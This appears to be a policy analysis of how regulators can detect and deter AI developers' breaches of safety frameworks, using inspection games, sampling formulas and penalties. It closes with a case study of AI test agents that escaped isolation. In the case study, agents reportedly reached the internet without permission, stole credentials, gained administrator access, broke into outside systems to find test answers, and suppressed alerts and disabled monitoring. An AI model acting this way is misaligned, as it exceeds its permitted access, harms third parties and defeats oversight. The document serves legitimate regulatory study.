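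Weil could answer that mandatory insurance would give insurers the bargaining power to demand access. But insurers would use that access to estimate expected losses. A company that broke its framework by skipping a promised test on a model that seemed harmless might pay no more for its insurance.

### Which checks need an auditor

Much of the work of checking implementation does not require a specialist. The table shows where the regulator's inspectors and an outside auditor differ, assuming the auditor is competent and honest.

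| Task | Regulator's own staff | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Compare dates, model versions and signatures with logs | Equally good, once they have the records | Equally good |
| Compare one developer's filings with tips, complaints and other developers' filings | Better, because they receive confidential reports | Usually sees only its clients' records |
| Question staff under oath and seek penalties | Can do this through an attorney general or a court | Cannot |
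| Check every promise at every developer each year | Too few staff at present | Better, because the developer pays for the time |
| Judge whether a test was skilful or a monitor works | Need specialists, whom they could hire or borrow | Better, if it employs such specialists |
| Follow internal systems as they change | Could do this with resident inspectors | Could do this with embedded evaluators |

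Regulators most need specialists where the framework itself calls for judgement. Inspectors can check the company's records to see whether it ran 16 attempts at each hacking task, but it takes a specialist to judge whether its engineers gave the model suitable tools and instructions for those attempts. A regulator without its own specialists could ask a government institute such as AISI to do this.

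Access is a separate obstacle. An NRC inspector can walk into a control room unannounced, but a California official has to subpoena copies of an AI developer's records. An auditor can read them on site because the company has agreed to it. Legislators could give state inspectors the same access without requiring an audit. They could also have auditors check every promise each year and a small team of officials repeat a random share of those checks, as the engineers did in Gujarat.

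## Choosing what to inspect and setting penalties that deter

A small team of officials can check only some of a developer's promises, so it will miss some violations. It can still deter violations if the developer expects the penalty to exceed what it would save by breaking its promises. That expectation depends on how likely the developer thinks it is to have to pay and how large a penalty the law allows.

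### When breaking a promise pays

A company that cares only about money will keep a promise if:

chance of being penalised × penalty > what the violation saves

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, build their theory on the rule that a fine deters a violation when the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it exceeds the gain from the violation. A hypothetical developer with $20 billion in annual revenue might save $50 million by skipping a promised step, such as a round of tests that would delay a release. If the most it can lose is a $1 million fine, it profits from skipping the step even if the regulator is certain to find out. A fine of 3% of revenue, or $600 million, deters it once the chance of paying exceeds 50/600, or about 8%.

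After officials find a violation, they must still bring a case and win it before the developer pays a fine. Suppose they have a 40% chance of discovering the skipped step, bring a case half the time when they do, and win half their cases. The developer then has a 10% chance of paying, which makes the expected fine $60 million, still enough to deter it. But this assumes a fine of 3%, the maximum in the EU. If the developer expects a fine of only $100 million, the chance of paying would have to exceed 50% to deter it.

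*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds the company's other losses to the fine. In California, these could matter more than the fine. If exposure would also cost the developer $200 million in lost business, a chance of being caught of just under 25% would be enough to deter it. The law firm Steptoe warns developers that they could lose public goodwill over a breach. But customers may not care about a missed test if the model works well, and they can react only if they hear about it.

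A court can also take away the savings by ordering the company to carry out the step it skipped. If the developer then has to spend the $50 million and pay a $1 million fine, it still gains on average by skipping the step unless the chance of being caught exceeds 98%. With a $600 million fine, that threshold falls to 7.7%. But a court order can't undo the advantage of an early release. SB 53 provides for civil penalties and does not mention such orders, but the Attorney General might obtain one under California's unfair competition law, which covers unlawful business practices in general.

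In serious cases the AI Office can ask a provider to withdraw a model from the market, as Wilson Sonsini notes. If the model earns $5 billion a year, one month off the market would cost the provider more than $400 million in revenue. Officials would find it hard to justify a withdrawal for a minor breach, because customers who rely on the model would suffer too.

A developer that commits repeated violations is more likely to be caught, but that alone may not deter it. If the developer skips the step at four releases, each with an independent 10% chance of discovery, officials have a 34% chance of catching it at least once. But the developer also saves four times as much, so if officials penalise only the violations they find, each one is as profitable as before. Repetition becomes less attractive if the first discovery leads officials to the others, or if the penalty rises each time.

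### What the three laws allow

The table compares the penalties, using AGORA's text of SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026) and the European Commission's text of the AI Act.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
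| What affects the amount | Severity | Severity | Nature, gravity and duration, with regard to proportionality and to commitments under the Code of Practice |
| Intent or negligence required? | Not stated | Not stated | Yes |
| Who decides | A court, if the Attorney General sues | A court, if the Attorney General sues | The Commission, subject to review by the EU's Court of Justice |
| Maximum for one violation by the invented developer | $1 million | $1 million | $600 million |

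Both state laws penalise the same four failures: not publishing or sending a required document, making a false statement that the law prohibits, not reporting an incident, and not following the company's own framework.

Earlier versions of both laws set higher maximum penalties. SB 53 would have allowed penalties of up to $10 million, according to the California Assembly. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* reports that New York's maximums were originally $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Even those amounts would not have deterred a single violation that saved a developer $50 million.

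The total could be much higher if a court finds many violations, but neither state law defines a violation. Suppose the developer promises to monitor three models and leaves the monitoring off for 90 days. The next table shows the maximum penalty under different ways of counting violations, assuming that New York's penalty for later violations applies to every violation after the first.

| What counts as one violation | Number | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
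|---|---|---|---|
| The whole failure | 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Each model | 3 | $3 million | $7 million |
| Each day | 90 | $90 million | $268 million |
| Each model on each day | 270 | $270 million | $808 million |

If switching off the monitoring saved $50 million, only the last two methods could deter the developer. Fortune (2026) reports that penalties under SB 53 could run into millions of dollars, depending on the violation's severity and duration. But the law mentions only severity, which determines the amount up to the $1 million limit.

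The wording of New York's law weighs against counting framework violations by the day. Its registration rules impose $1,000 "for each day" that a company fails to file, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026). A court could infer that legislators would have used the same words for framework violations if they had wanted a daily count. The act also doesn't say whether a "subsequent" violation must come after a court has ruled on the first. If it must, the maximum for 90 daily violations in a first case would be $90 million.

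The AI Act avoids much of this uncertainty because the Commission directly considers how long a violation lasted. The percentage also makes the fine rise with a company's turnover, while the €15 million alternative keeps it from being trivial for providers with turnover below €500 million.

If every violation carried the maximum penalty, a company that had missed the deadline for a test would have less reason to run it at all, because the penalty would be the same either way. Economists call the incentive to avoid the worse violation "marginal deterrence". *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, a survey by Polinsky and Shavell (2005), covers the topic. All three laws let the penalty reflect how serious the breach was.

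### Why inspections should be unpredictable

The chance of being caught also depends on what the company expects inspectors to do. Game theorists model this as an inspection game, in which an inspector with limited resources decides when to check and the inspected party decides whether to break the rules.

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, gives the example of ticket checks on Munich's public transport. Suppose a ticket costs €3, the fine for travelling without one is €60, and checking a passenger costs €1.50. If inspectors never checked tickets, selfish passengers would stop buying them. If inspectors checked everyone, all passengers would buy tickets and the checks would bring in no fines. Neither situation is stable, because in either case one side would want to change its behaviour.

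In equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour. The inspectors check 5% of passengers at random (the fare divided by the fine), so a passenger expects to pay €3 with or without a ticket. The share of passengers who travel without a ticket is 2.5% (the cost of a check divided by the fine), so the fines just cover the cost of the checks.

In reality, Munich's inspectors recovered only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because habitual fare dodgers often recognised them before they could check anyone. A regulator that always requested records from the week after a release would have a similar problem, because the company could keep those records in order and neglect the rest.

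Avenhaus also shows how much keeping the timing of inspections secret can lower the penalty needed to deter violations. Suppose a company could gain $50 million by leaving a safeguard off for a year. The inspector comes once during the year and again at the end, and each inspection is certain to detect that the safeguard has been off. If the company can see when the first inspection happens, it can switch the safeguard off immediately afterwards. The inspector then does best to come halfway through the year, which limits the gain to $25 million, so the penalty must exceed that amount. If the timing is random and the company can't tell whether the first inspection has happened, a penalty of just over $18 million is enough.

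An AI regulator could achieve something similar with tamper-evident logs. If officials pick past dates at random and request the logs for those days, the company cannot know when it creates a record whether officials will later ask for it.

### Why a higher fine may lead to fewer inspections

In the inspection game, a larger fine reduces how often the regulator checks in equilibrium but doesn't change how often the developer violates its framework. Suppose a developer saves $50 million by skipping a step, and checking the release's records always reveals the skipped step and leads to a $600 million fine. In equilibrium, the regulator checks 8.3% of releases. If a check costs the regulator $200,000 and it values catching a violation at $10 million, the developer skips the step at 2% of releases, the rate at which a check is just worth its cost to the regulator.

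Suppose legislators double the fine to $1.2 billion. The regulator then needs to check only 4.2% of releases to make the developer indifferent, but the violation rate stays at 2% because it depends on the regulator's costs and priorities. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) calls this the "paradox of penalties". In the laboratory experiments it cites, higher penalties reduced inspections, but offenders responded to penalties more than the theory predicts. A higher fine would therefore probably improve compliance somewhat and save inspectors' time.

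The paradox arises because the regulator decides each time whether an inspection is worth the trouble. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) describes a version of the game, called leadership, in which the inspector first announces a strategy and commits to it. If the regulator commits to checking 10% of releases, a developer that saves $50 million by not complying can expect to lose $60 million, so it complies every time.

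A regulator that deterred every violation would find none, and its inspections might look like a waste of money. Legislators could protect the inspections by setting a minimum rate in law and funding it. The regulator could publish the rate but keep secret which releases it will inspect. It could also give the job to someone who is rewarded separately for inspecting, such as an auditor, although *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* notes that the auditor might collude with the company.

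### How many records to check

Nuclear inspectors use a formula to decide how many items to check. The IAEA (1982) explains it in a technical manual. With the symbols simplified, it is:

n = N(1 − b^(1/d))

Here N is the number of items, d is the number of defective ones, b is the accepted chance of missing all of them, and n is the number to check, rounded up. Each defective item has a chance of 1 − n/N of being left out of the sample, so the chance that all d are left out is roughly (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to b and solving for n gives the formula.

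Suppose an AI developer has 200 release records, ten of which show a departure from its framework. Officials want a 90% chance of finding at least one of the ten, so b, the chance of missing them all, is 0.1. The tenth root of 0.1 is about 0.794, and 200 × (1 − 0.794) is about 41.1, which officials round up to 42 records to check.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2022) point out in *Investigation of Revised Sampling Method for on-site National Safeguards Inspection* that the formula slightly overstates the number. It uses an approximation that inspectors could work out on a hand-held calculator. An exact calculation gives 41 records in this example. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* found that the two methods never differ by more than three items in cases relevant to nuclear safeguards.

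Officials need a much larger sample if the departures are rare:

| Departures among 200 records | Records to check for a 90% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 180 |
| 2 | 137 |
| 5 | 74 |
| 10 | 42 |
| 20 | 22 |

Nuclear inspectors calculate d, the number of containers someone would have to empty, from the amount of material that matters. In one of the IAEA's examples, a plant has 360 containers with 0.375 kg of plutonium each. Someone who wanted 8 kg would have to empty about 21 of them, and inspectors need to check 48 containers for a 95% chance of finding at least one that was emptied. An AI regulator would have to decide for itself how many departures from a framework it could accept missing. It might accept several in minor paperwork but none in tests of biological weapons capability, so officials would check every record of those tests.

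If the fine is large enough, officials can deter a violation with much less than a 90% chance of finding it. If they check 42 of 200 records at random, they have a 21% chance of finding any particular departure. If discovery always led to a $600 million fine, the expected penalty would be $126 million, far more than the $50 million the developer would save by the departure. Checking only 17 records would still be enough to deter it. A $1 million fine would not deter the developer even if officials checked all 200.

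Officials can also sort the records into groups, such as cyber tests and safeguard settings, and apply the formula to each group. A company gains little by spreading its violations across several groups. The IAEA's manual gives an example with three ways of spreading a loss of 1,500 kg of uranium across seven groups at a fuel plant. The chance of missing the whole loss was between 4.3% and 4.9%, just below the 5% that inspectors had accepted. Avenhaus recommends inspecting more heavily for more profitable violations.

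The formula assumes that inspectors recognise every defect they see. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives an example where they don't. An auditor checks eight of a company's 20 controls each year and spots a flaw in a checked control 80% of the time. The chance of catching a particular flaw is 32% in one year and about 69% over three. Better tools or better targeting would raise both figures. But the three-year figure assumes that the chance of catching the flaw each year is independent of earlier audits. An auditor who doesn't understand how a monitoring system works may miss the same flaw every time.

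The formula fails completely if the developer withholds the bad records. A developer that skipped steps at ten of its 200 releases could give officials a list of only the other 190, and officials could check every record on that list and find nothing wrong. Officials therefore need to confirm that the list is complete before they draw a sample from it.

### Harrington's puzzle

Some companies comply even when the expected fine seems too small to deter them. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington tried to explain why this was common under American environmental law. *Regulatory Dealing*, by Heyes and Rickman, reports that companies complied much of the time even though the EPA rarely pursued the violations it observed, and the expected penalty when it did was small compared with the cost of complying.

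Harrington's explanation was that a regulator can deter more violations with limited penalties by targeting companies it has already caught. In a simplified version, complying costs a company $10 million a year. A company in the ordinary group has a 10% chance of inspection each year. If inspectors find a violation, they impose no fine but move the company to a target group, where the chance of inspection is 50% and the fine is $15 million. The company can return to the ordinary group only by passing an inspection.

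A company in the target group can expect to pay $7.5 million a year in fines if it violates the rules, less than the $10 million a year it costs to comply. But if it complies, it will wait an average of two years for an inspection, spending $20 million on compliance, and then move to the ordinary group, where it will pay nothing for an average of ten years. Violating for those 12 years in the target group would cost $90 million, so the company complies while it is in that group.

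In this example, however, the company complies in only about two years out of 12. Targeting makes a weak penalty more effective, but a company can still break the rules until inspectors first catch it. A regulator worried about catastrophic risks may be unable to accept that, so it would also need to check developers with clean records.

Targeting also can't make a very small penalty deter violations. Suppose a developer saves $50 million a year by violating its framework, and the regulator inspects the target group every year and fines each violator $1 million. Complying for one year to leave the group costs $50 million, while paying the fine for that year and the next ten costs $11 million, so the developer would rather stay in the target group.

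Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, shows that Harrington's result depends heavily on assuming that all companies are the same and that the regulator knows what compliance costs them. Neither assumption is likely to be true of AI developers, since a promised test may delay one company by a day and another by a month.

Another explanation for the puzzle, suggested by Heyes and Rickman, is that a regulator may tolerate some violations in return for better compliance elsewhere. An AI regulator might overlook a late summary if the developer agreed to fix its monitoring. This could make sense when officials can pursue only a few cases, but outsiders would find it hard to tell such a bargain from neglect.

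### What more inspections changed in Gujarat

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a field experiment in Gujarat that tested whether more inspections improve compliance. The researchers worked with the same state regulator as in their experiment on environmental auditors. They doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of factories and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random.

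The extra visits increased compliance only slightly, according to Duflo and colleagues. Factories in the group were more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected and cited for breaking pollution standards, but the regulator was no more likely to find extreme polluters.

Duflo and colleagues attribute this mainly to poor targeting. When officials chose which factories to visit, half the factories got less than one inspection a year, while those they expected to be dirtiest might get ten. The researchers used the experiment to build a model of the regulator's decisions, in which inspections chosen by officials reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

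Penalties help explain the difference. In an earlier version of the study, Duflo and colleagues estimated that the costs of regulation fell mostly on extremely polluting plants. The average visit therefore cost factories about half as much in the group with extra inspections as in the other group. More visits made inspectors more likely to catch a moderate polluter, but did not necessarily make that polluter more likely to pay much.

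The experiment suggests that the number of checks or warning letters is a poor way to judge an AI regulator. Officials can check risky developers and important promises more often and still keep inspections unpredictable by choosing the dates and records at random.

Officials in Gujarat also had years of experience, but their information on pollution was still poor. A new AI regulator would know less about which developers were likely to break their promises. It should therefore keep some checks purely random, partly to find out whether it is targeting the right companies.

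### Lower penalties for companies that confess

Officials can save effort if companies report their own violations. Kaplow and Shavell show that the law can encourage this without weakening deterrence. The fine for a company that confesses should equal what it would pay, on average, if it stayed silent.

Suppose the invented developer has a 10% chance of paying a $600 million fine for skipping a step. Its expected penalty is $60 million, so the law should set the penalty slightly below that for a developer that confesses. The developer still has no reason to skip the step, because doing so would save only $50 million. If it has already skipped the step, it can expect to pay less by confessing, and officials can spend their time checking companies that have not confessed. A company that dislikes risk has a further reason to confess, because it replaces a possible $600 million loss with a smaller,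 certain one.

The discount must not be too generous. If the reduced penalty were only $20 million, a company could skip the step, report itself and still come out $30 million ahead. The threat of inspection also has to be credible. If the developer believed it had only a 2% chance of being caught, staying silent would cost an expected $12 million, so it would not confess and pay $60 million. Regulators have little evidence yet about how likely they are to catch an AI developer, so they would have to set the discount partly by guesswork.

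Many laws encourage self-reporting by adding a separate penalty for failing to report. Kaplow and Shavell give the example of hit-and-run laws, which generally make it a crime for a driver not to report an accident. SB 53 and the RAISE Act penalize developers for not reporting critical safety incidents, but do not require them to report every breach of their frameworks. Neither law sets a lower penalty for a company that reports its own violation, though a court might treat the violation as less severe.

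The bans on false statements create a small incentive to be honest. A developer in California that skips a test and admits it may face up to $1 million for one violation. If it claims to have run the test, it may face up to $2 million for two. Considering only the maximum penalties, admitting the breach is cheaper if the chance of being caught lying exceeds 50%. In New York, the false statement might count as a later violation with a maximum of $3 million, bringing the total to $4 million and lowering the threshold to 25%. A developer can also avoid both the admission and the false statement by not mentioning the test, if this doesn't mislead readers or leave out something its transparency report must contain.

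## The OpenAI case: what regulators could establish after the Hugging Face incident

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into another company's systems. California's safety law did not require OpenAI to report the break-in, but the state sued it four months later. The lawsuit is the first large enforcement case over how a frontier developer runs its internal tests.

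### The break-in and the warnings before it

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack, using ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model has to exploit flaws in software. To see the most the models could do, it ran them without some of the safeguards in its public products. It meant to keep the models off the internet, but they got online and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to look for the answers to the tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of a model OpenAI sells, also took part.

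Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack. It published a notice on 16 July without knowing whose model had attacked it, as the software developer Willison points out in a chronology. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI's staff to unusual activity in the company's research systems. A day later they found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack, and that it had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. OpenAI announced its involvement the day after that.

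The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August revealed that its staff had seen earlier signs:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On 5 July, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of a server that supplied software to the tests. They took it offline and restricted access, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

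The managers who handled the July problem did not understand the message board's significance. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack about eight weeks after the first sighting.

OpenAI (2026) mentioned none of these signs in its first statement, on 21 July. It wrote that its tests ran in "a highly isolated environment" and that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The claim of internal discovery is consistent with the alert of 19 July, but readers could not have known that staff had noticed trouble in May. OpenAI's review was only days old, so the people who wrote the statement may not have known either. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face published a 23-page report a week later, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its earlier post.

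### Anthropic searches its old tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs of hacking tests in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Staff began the review on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents across six runs. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic told the affected organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July.

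In the most serious incident, a fictional target had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 took passwords and reached a database of real records, and continued after recognising that the system was real. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. In the third, a research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the tests.

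The two victims Anthropic had reached had noticed nothing, so neither could have alerted a regulator. The evidence had been in Anthropic's files for up to three months without anyone looking for it. An official checking runs at random would have had to read about 45,000 of them for a 90% chance of picking at least one of the six, by the formula that nuclear inspectors use. Anthropic's staff found them in two days because they knew what to search for. A regulator could order every developer to run the same kind of search and report the number of hits, but it would then need to check that the searches were thorough.

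On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported an incident from its own cyber tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that this incident also involved Claude Mythos 5.

### From a warning letter to a lawsuit

Fifteen attorneys general from other states wrote to OpenAI first. In a letter of 3 August published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), they told the company to preserve 11 kinds of material, including anything about earlier intrusions, staff complaints about safeguards, and the people who knew of them. They warned that a court could punish OpenAI for destroying evidence. They also asked it to stop this kind of hacking test and not to punish whistleblowers.

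The attorneys general had no records of their own and quoted press reports. People familiar with OpenAI's practices had told Reuters that staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from tests. Reuters also reported that monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests. Three weeks before OpenAI published its technical report, people talking to journalists had given officials a rough idea of what to ask for.

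California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on the 30th. His office's announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving OpenAI and its models, and asks anyone with information to come forward. Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, 47 days after the subpoena, and repeated that appeal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

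### What the state alleges, and on what evidence

The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the company OpenAI Group PBC as defendants. The state makes its allegations "based on information and belief", a standard phrase meaning that it thinks they are true but has not yet proved them. No court has ruled on any of them.

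The state mainly argues that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tested its models. The table lists each allegation with the public evidence for it and the assurance it would contradict if true. The allegation about OpenAI's Preparedness Framework comes from Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint. The allegation about Australia comes from IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

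| Allegation | Public evidence | Assurance at issue |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment | OpenAI's technical report; Hugging Face's investigation | OpenAI tests its models in secure research environments |
| OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped | OpenAI's account of late May, 27 June and 5 July | Tests run under strict control and constant oversight |
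| OpenAI lacked the continuous monitoring that its Preparedness Framework called for | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack only on 20 July | The framework itself; statements that OpenAI monitors its models robustly |
| Agents entered other outside systems, including Australian government websites in June | Discoveries by OpenAI and third parties | Secure test environments |
| Agents gained administrator access to critical OpenAI systems | OpenAI's technical report | Secure test environments and robust monitoring |
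| OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing | OpenAI's own admission to the Attorney General's office | Strict control |

Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI, which had no reason to invent its own failures, so the basic facts are hard for the company to dispute. The state also uses later OpenAI publications, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). In October the company reported that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a month later it found that more capable models are harder to supervise. These later reports are weaker evidence of what OpenAI knew in July, and using them against the company may lead other developers to publish less.

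The state will find it harder to prove what OpenAI knew. It alleges that the company "knowingly" developed its models without adequate safeguards and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI's report shows that some employees saw agents misbehave, but not that anyone senior understood what this meant. The state also alleges that OpenAI learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's account is slightly more favourable to the company. It says OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, though the company needed Hugging Face's help to connect the alert to the attack.

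The state writes in its complaint that OpenAI lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing", but Bonta's office has elsewhere called the Hugging Face attack "one of at least 80 cyber incidents", according to The Vanguard. These descriptions aren't equivalent, since an agent that briefly reached a forbidden website would count as a loss of control but hardly as a cyberattack. IBTimes UK points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that nobody has confirmed 80 separate attacks. Without a list of what happened each time, outsiders can't tell how many of the cases were serious.

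OpenAI has not denied the July attack. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Anthropic's incidents support his point that the problem is common. But a problem that every laboratory knows about is also easier to foresee, and the fact that it is common is no defence to a claim that OpenAI misdescribed its own precautions.

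### Why the state did not rely on SB 53

The caption of the complaint cites two laws, the Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance. Neither the caption nor the opening summary of the case invokes SB 53. The state mentions OpenAI's safety framework in the allegation about missing monitoring, and also alleges more generally that OpenAI broke "its own internal policies".

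One reason for avoiding SB 53 is that the attack did not trigger its duty to report critical safety incidents. But a large developer also violates SB 53 if it fails to follow its own framework, whether or not anyone is hurt. If OpenAI's framework required continuous monitoring of these tests and OpenAI did not have it, the state could have brought that claim too. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico, therefore goes a little too far in reporting that the incident fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules.

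Several difficulties with SB 53 probably made the older laws more attractive. The state would have to show that the Preparedness Framework was the document OpenAI had published under SB 53, and that the framework's monitoring promise covered a hacking test on a model that only staff used. OpenAI had already disputed in February which models needed the framework's safeguards against misalignment. It has also said that it deliberately left its deployment safeguards off to measure what the models could do without them. OpenAI holds the records that would settle these questions.

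The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. A statement that is likely to deceive the public can be fraudulent under this law, even if nobody meant to deceive. SB 53, by contrast, excuses false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The state can therefore use the framework as evidence that OpenAI's public assurances were misleading, without proving that the framework was legally binding.

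The word "unlawful" also lets the state base a claim on a breach of another law. The state could still use SB 53 in this way. It could also use California's law against entering computer systems without permission, but that law's main offences require a person to act "knowingly", and OpenAI could argue that no employee knew what the agents were doing until the incident was over.

To prove nuisance, the state must show an unreasonable interference that affects a community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the danger to businesses, public bodies and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. Californian courts have extended nuisance law to dangerous products before. In 2017 an appeal court largely upheld a ruling that made three companies pay to remove lead paint from homes, because two of them, and a predecessor of the third, had promoted it while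 knowing it was harmful. But in 2021 a judge in Orange County rejected a nuisance case against opioid makers, finding that the local governments had not proved that false marketing caused the harm. OpenAI could argue that its tests are meant to make models safer and that few people suffered any loss. The state would answer that the next system attacked might belong to a hospital.

The penalty is $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as a violation, two defendants would together owe $400,000. If it counted each of the roughly 17,600 steps in the attack on Hugging Face, they would owe $88 million. A court could instead count misleading statements. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations.

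The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices, though it may be hard to show what the company earned from a model it never sold. An injunction could matter more, because a judge could order OpenAI to keep a particular kind of monitoring running during every test. The company would be in contempt of court if it turned that monitoring off.

### The agreement of 2025

California's Attorney General already had a say in whether OpenAI used its charitable assets for their intended purpose, because the company began as a nonprofit and has its headquarters in San Francisco. Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, had similar powers. In 2025 OpenAI needed both states' approval to turn its business arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider its mission as well as its shareholders.

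The two attorneys general used that leverage to ask about safety. In September 2025 they wrote to OpenAI that its charitable mission required it to ensure that AI is deployed safely, and that their offices would enforce this duty, according to WTOP News' *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* (2025). Their immediate concern was the deaths of people who had confided in ChatGPT. On 28 October, after investigating for a year and a half, Bonta announced that he had won concessions ensuring that "safety will be prioritized" and that OpenAI would stay in California, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

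Thirteen months later, Bonta alleges that OpenAI's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. Such a culture, if it exists, is hard to reconcile with the concession he announced. But whether a company "prioritized" safety is as hard to verify as the vaguest sentence in a safety framework, because the company can always name something it did for safety. The complaint names the nonprofit as a defendant, but its caption doesn't cite charity law.

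The agreement also did little to keep the state informed. OpenAI's staff saw agents reach the internet in late May 2026, seven months after Bonta's announcement. In November, by its account, the state was still struggling to learn about such events.

### The answers to the subpoena

*California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that California accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. The state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information". The rest consisted of blog posts and a few dozen partly redacted messages to outsiders that described some incidents in general terms. The state says that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about and, according to Headwaters Wire, that it "failed to substantially comply" with the subpoena.

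Pusateri replied that OpenAI had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports that the company had published. Neither side has released the subpoena or the correspondence about it, so outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI withheld what the state had asked for or was still disputing the scope of a very broad demand. Seven weeks is a short time to produce a large set of documents, but OpenAI must have kept some record of the losses of control in order to count them, and it could have copied a list of about 80 events within that time.

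The lawsuit gives the state another way to get the records. During discovery, a stage of a civil case, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath, and a judge can penalise a party that refuses. OpenAI can first ask the judge to dismiss the case, which could delay discovery by months.

On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI announced that four outside evaluators would monitor its systems during tests before release (Mills, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*). This monitoring may help prevent another escape, but it gives the state no right to see what the evaluators find.

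### The European inquiries

European Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both briefed the Commission privately before disclosing the incidents publicly, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). Both companies have signed the Code of Practice, which commits them to reporting serious incidents. The officials said at the time that they would see whether they needed to follow up more formally.

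They did so in October, after a meeting of the EU's scientific panel. The AI Office sent both companies requests about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models, according to the Italian news site Punto Informatico. Bloomberg reports that the Commission also asked for more detail about the breaches and whether they had affected EU-based organisations. On 4 December a spokesperson said the Commission had received both companies' replies and was assessing them. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though the decision might slip to January.

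The companies' best defence may be that the AI Act does not apply. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that the Act therefore covers only models already on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would take effect if a model left its test environment and affected the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face.

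OpenAI's failures were in the precautions it took, or did not take, before the models escaped. If the Act applies only from the moment of escape, OpenAI could argue that it had no duty under the Act to take those precautions. The Commission could reply that Article 2 does not exempt testing "in real world conditions", but the phrase seems to describe deliberate trials outside a laboratory, not an accident. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

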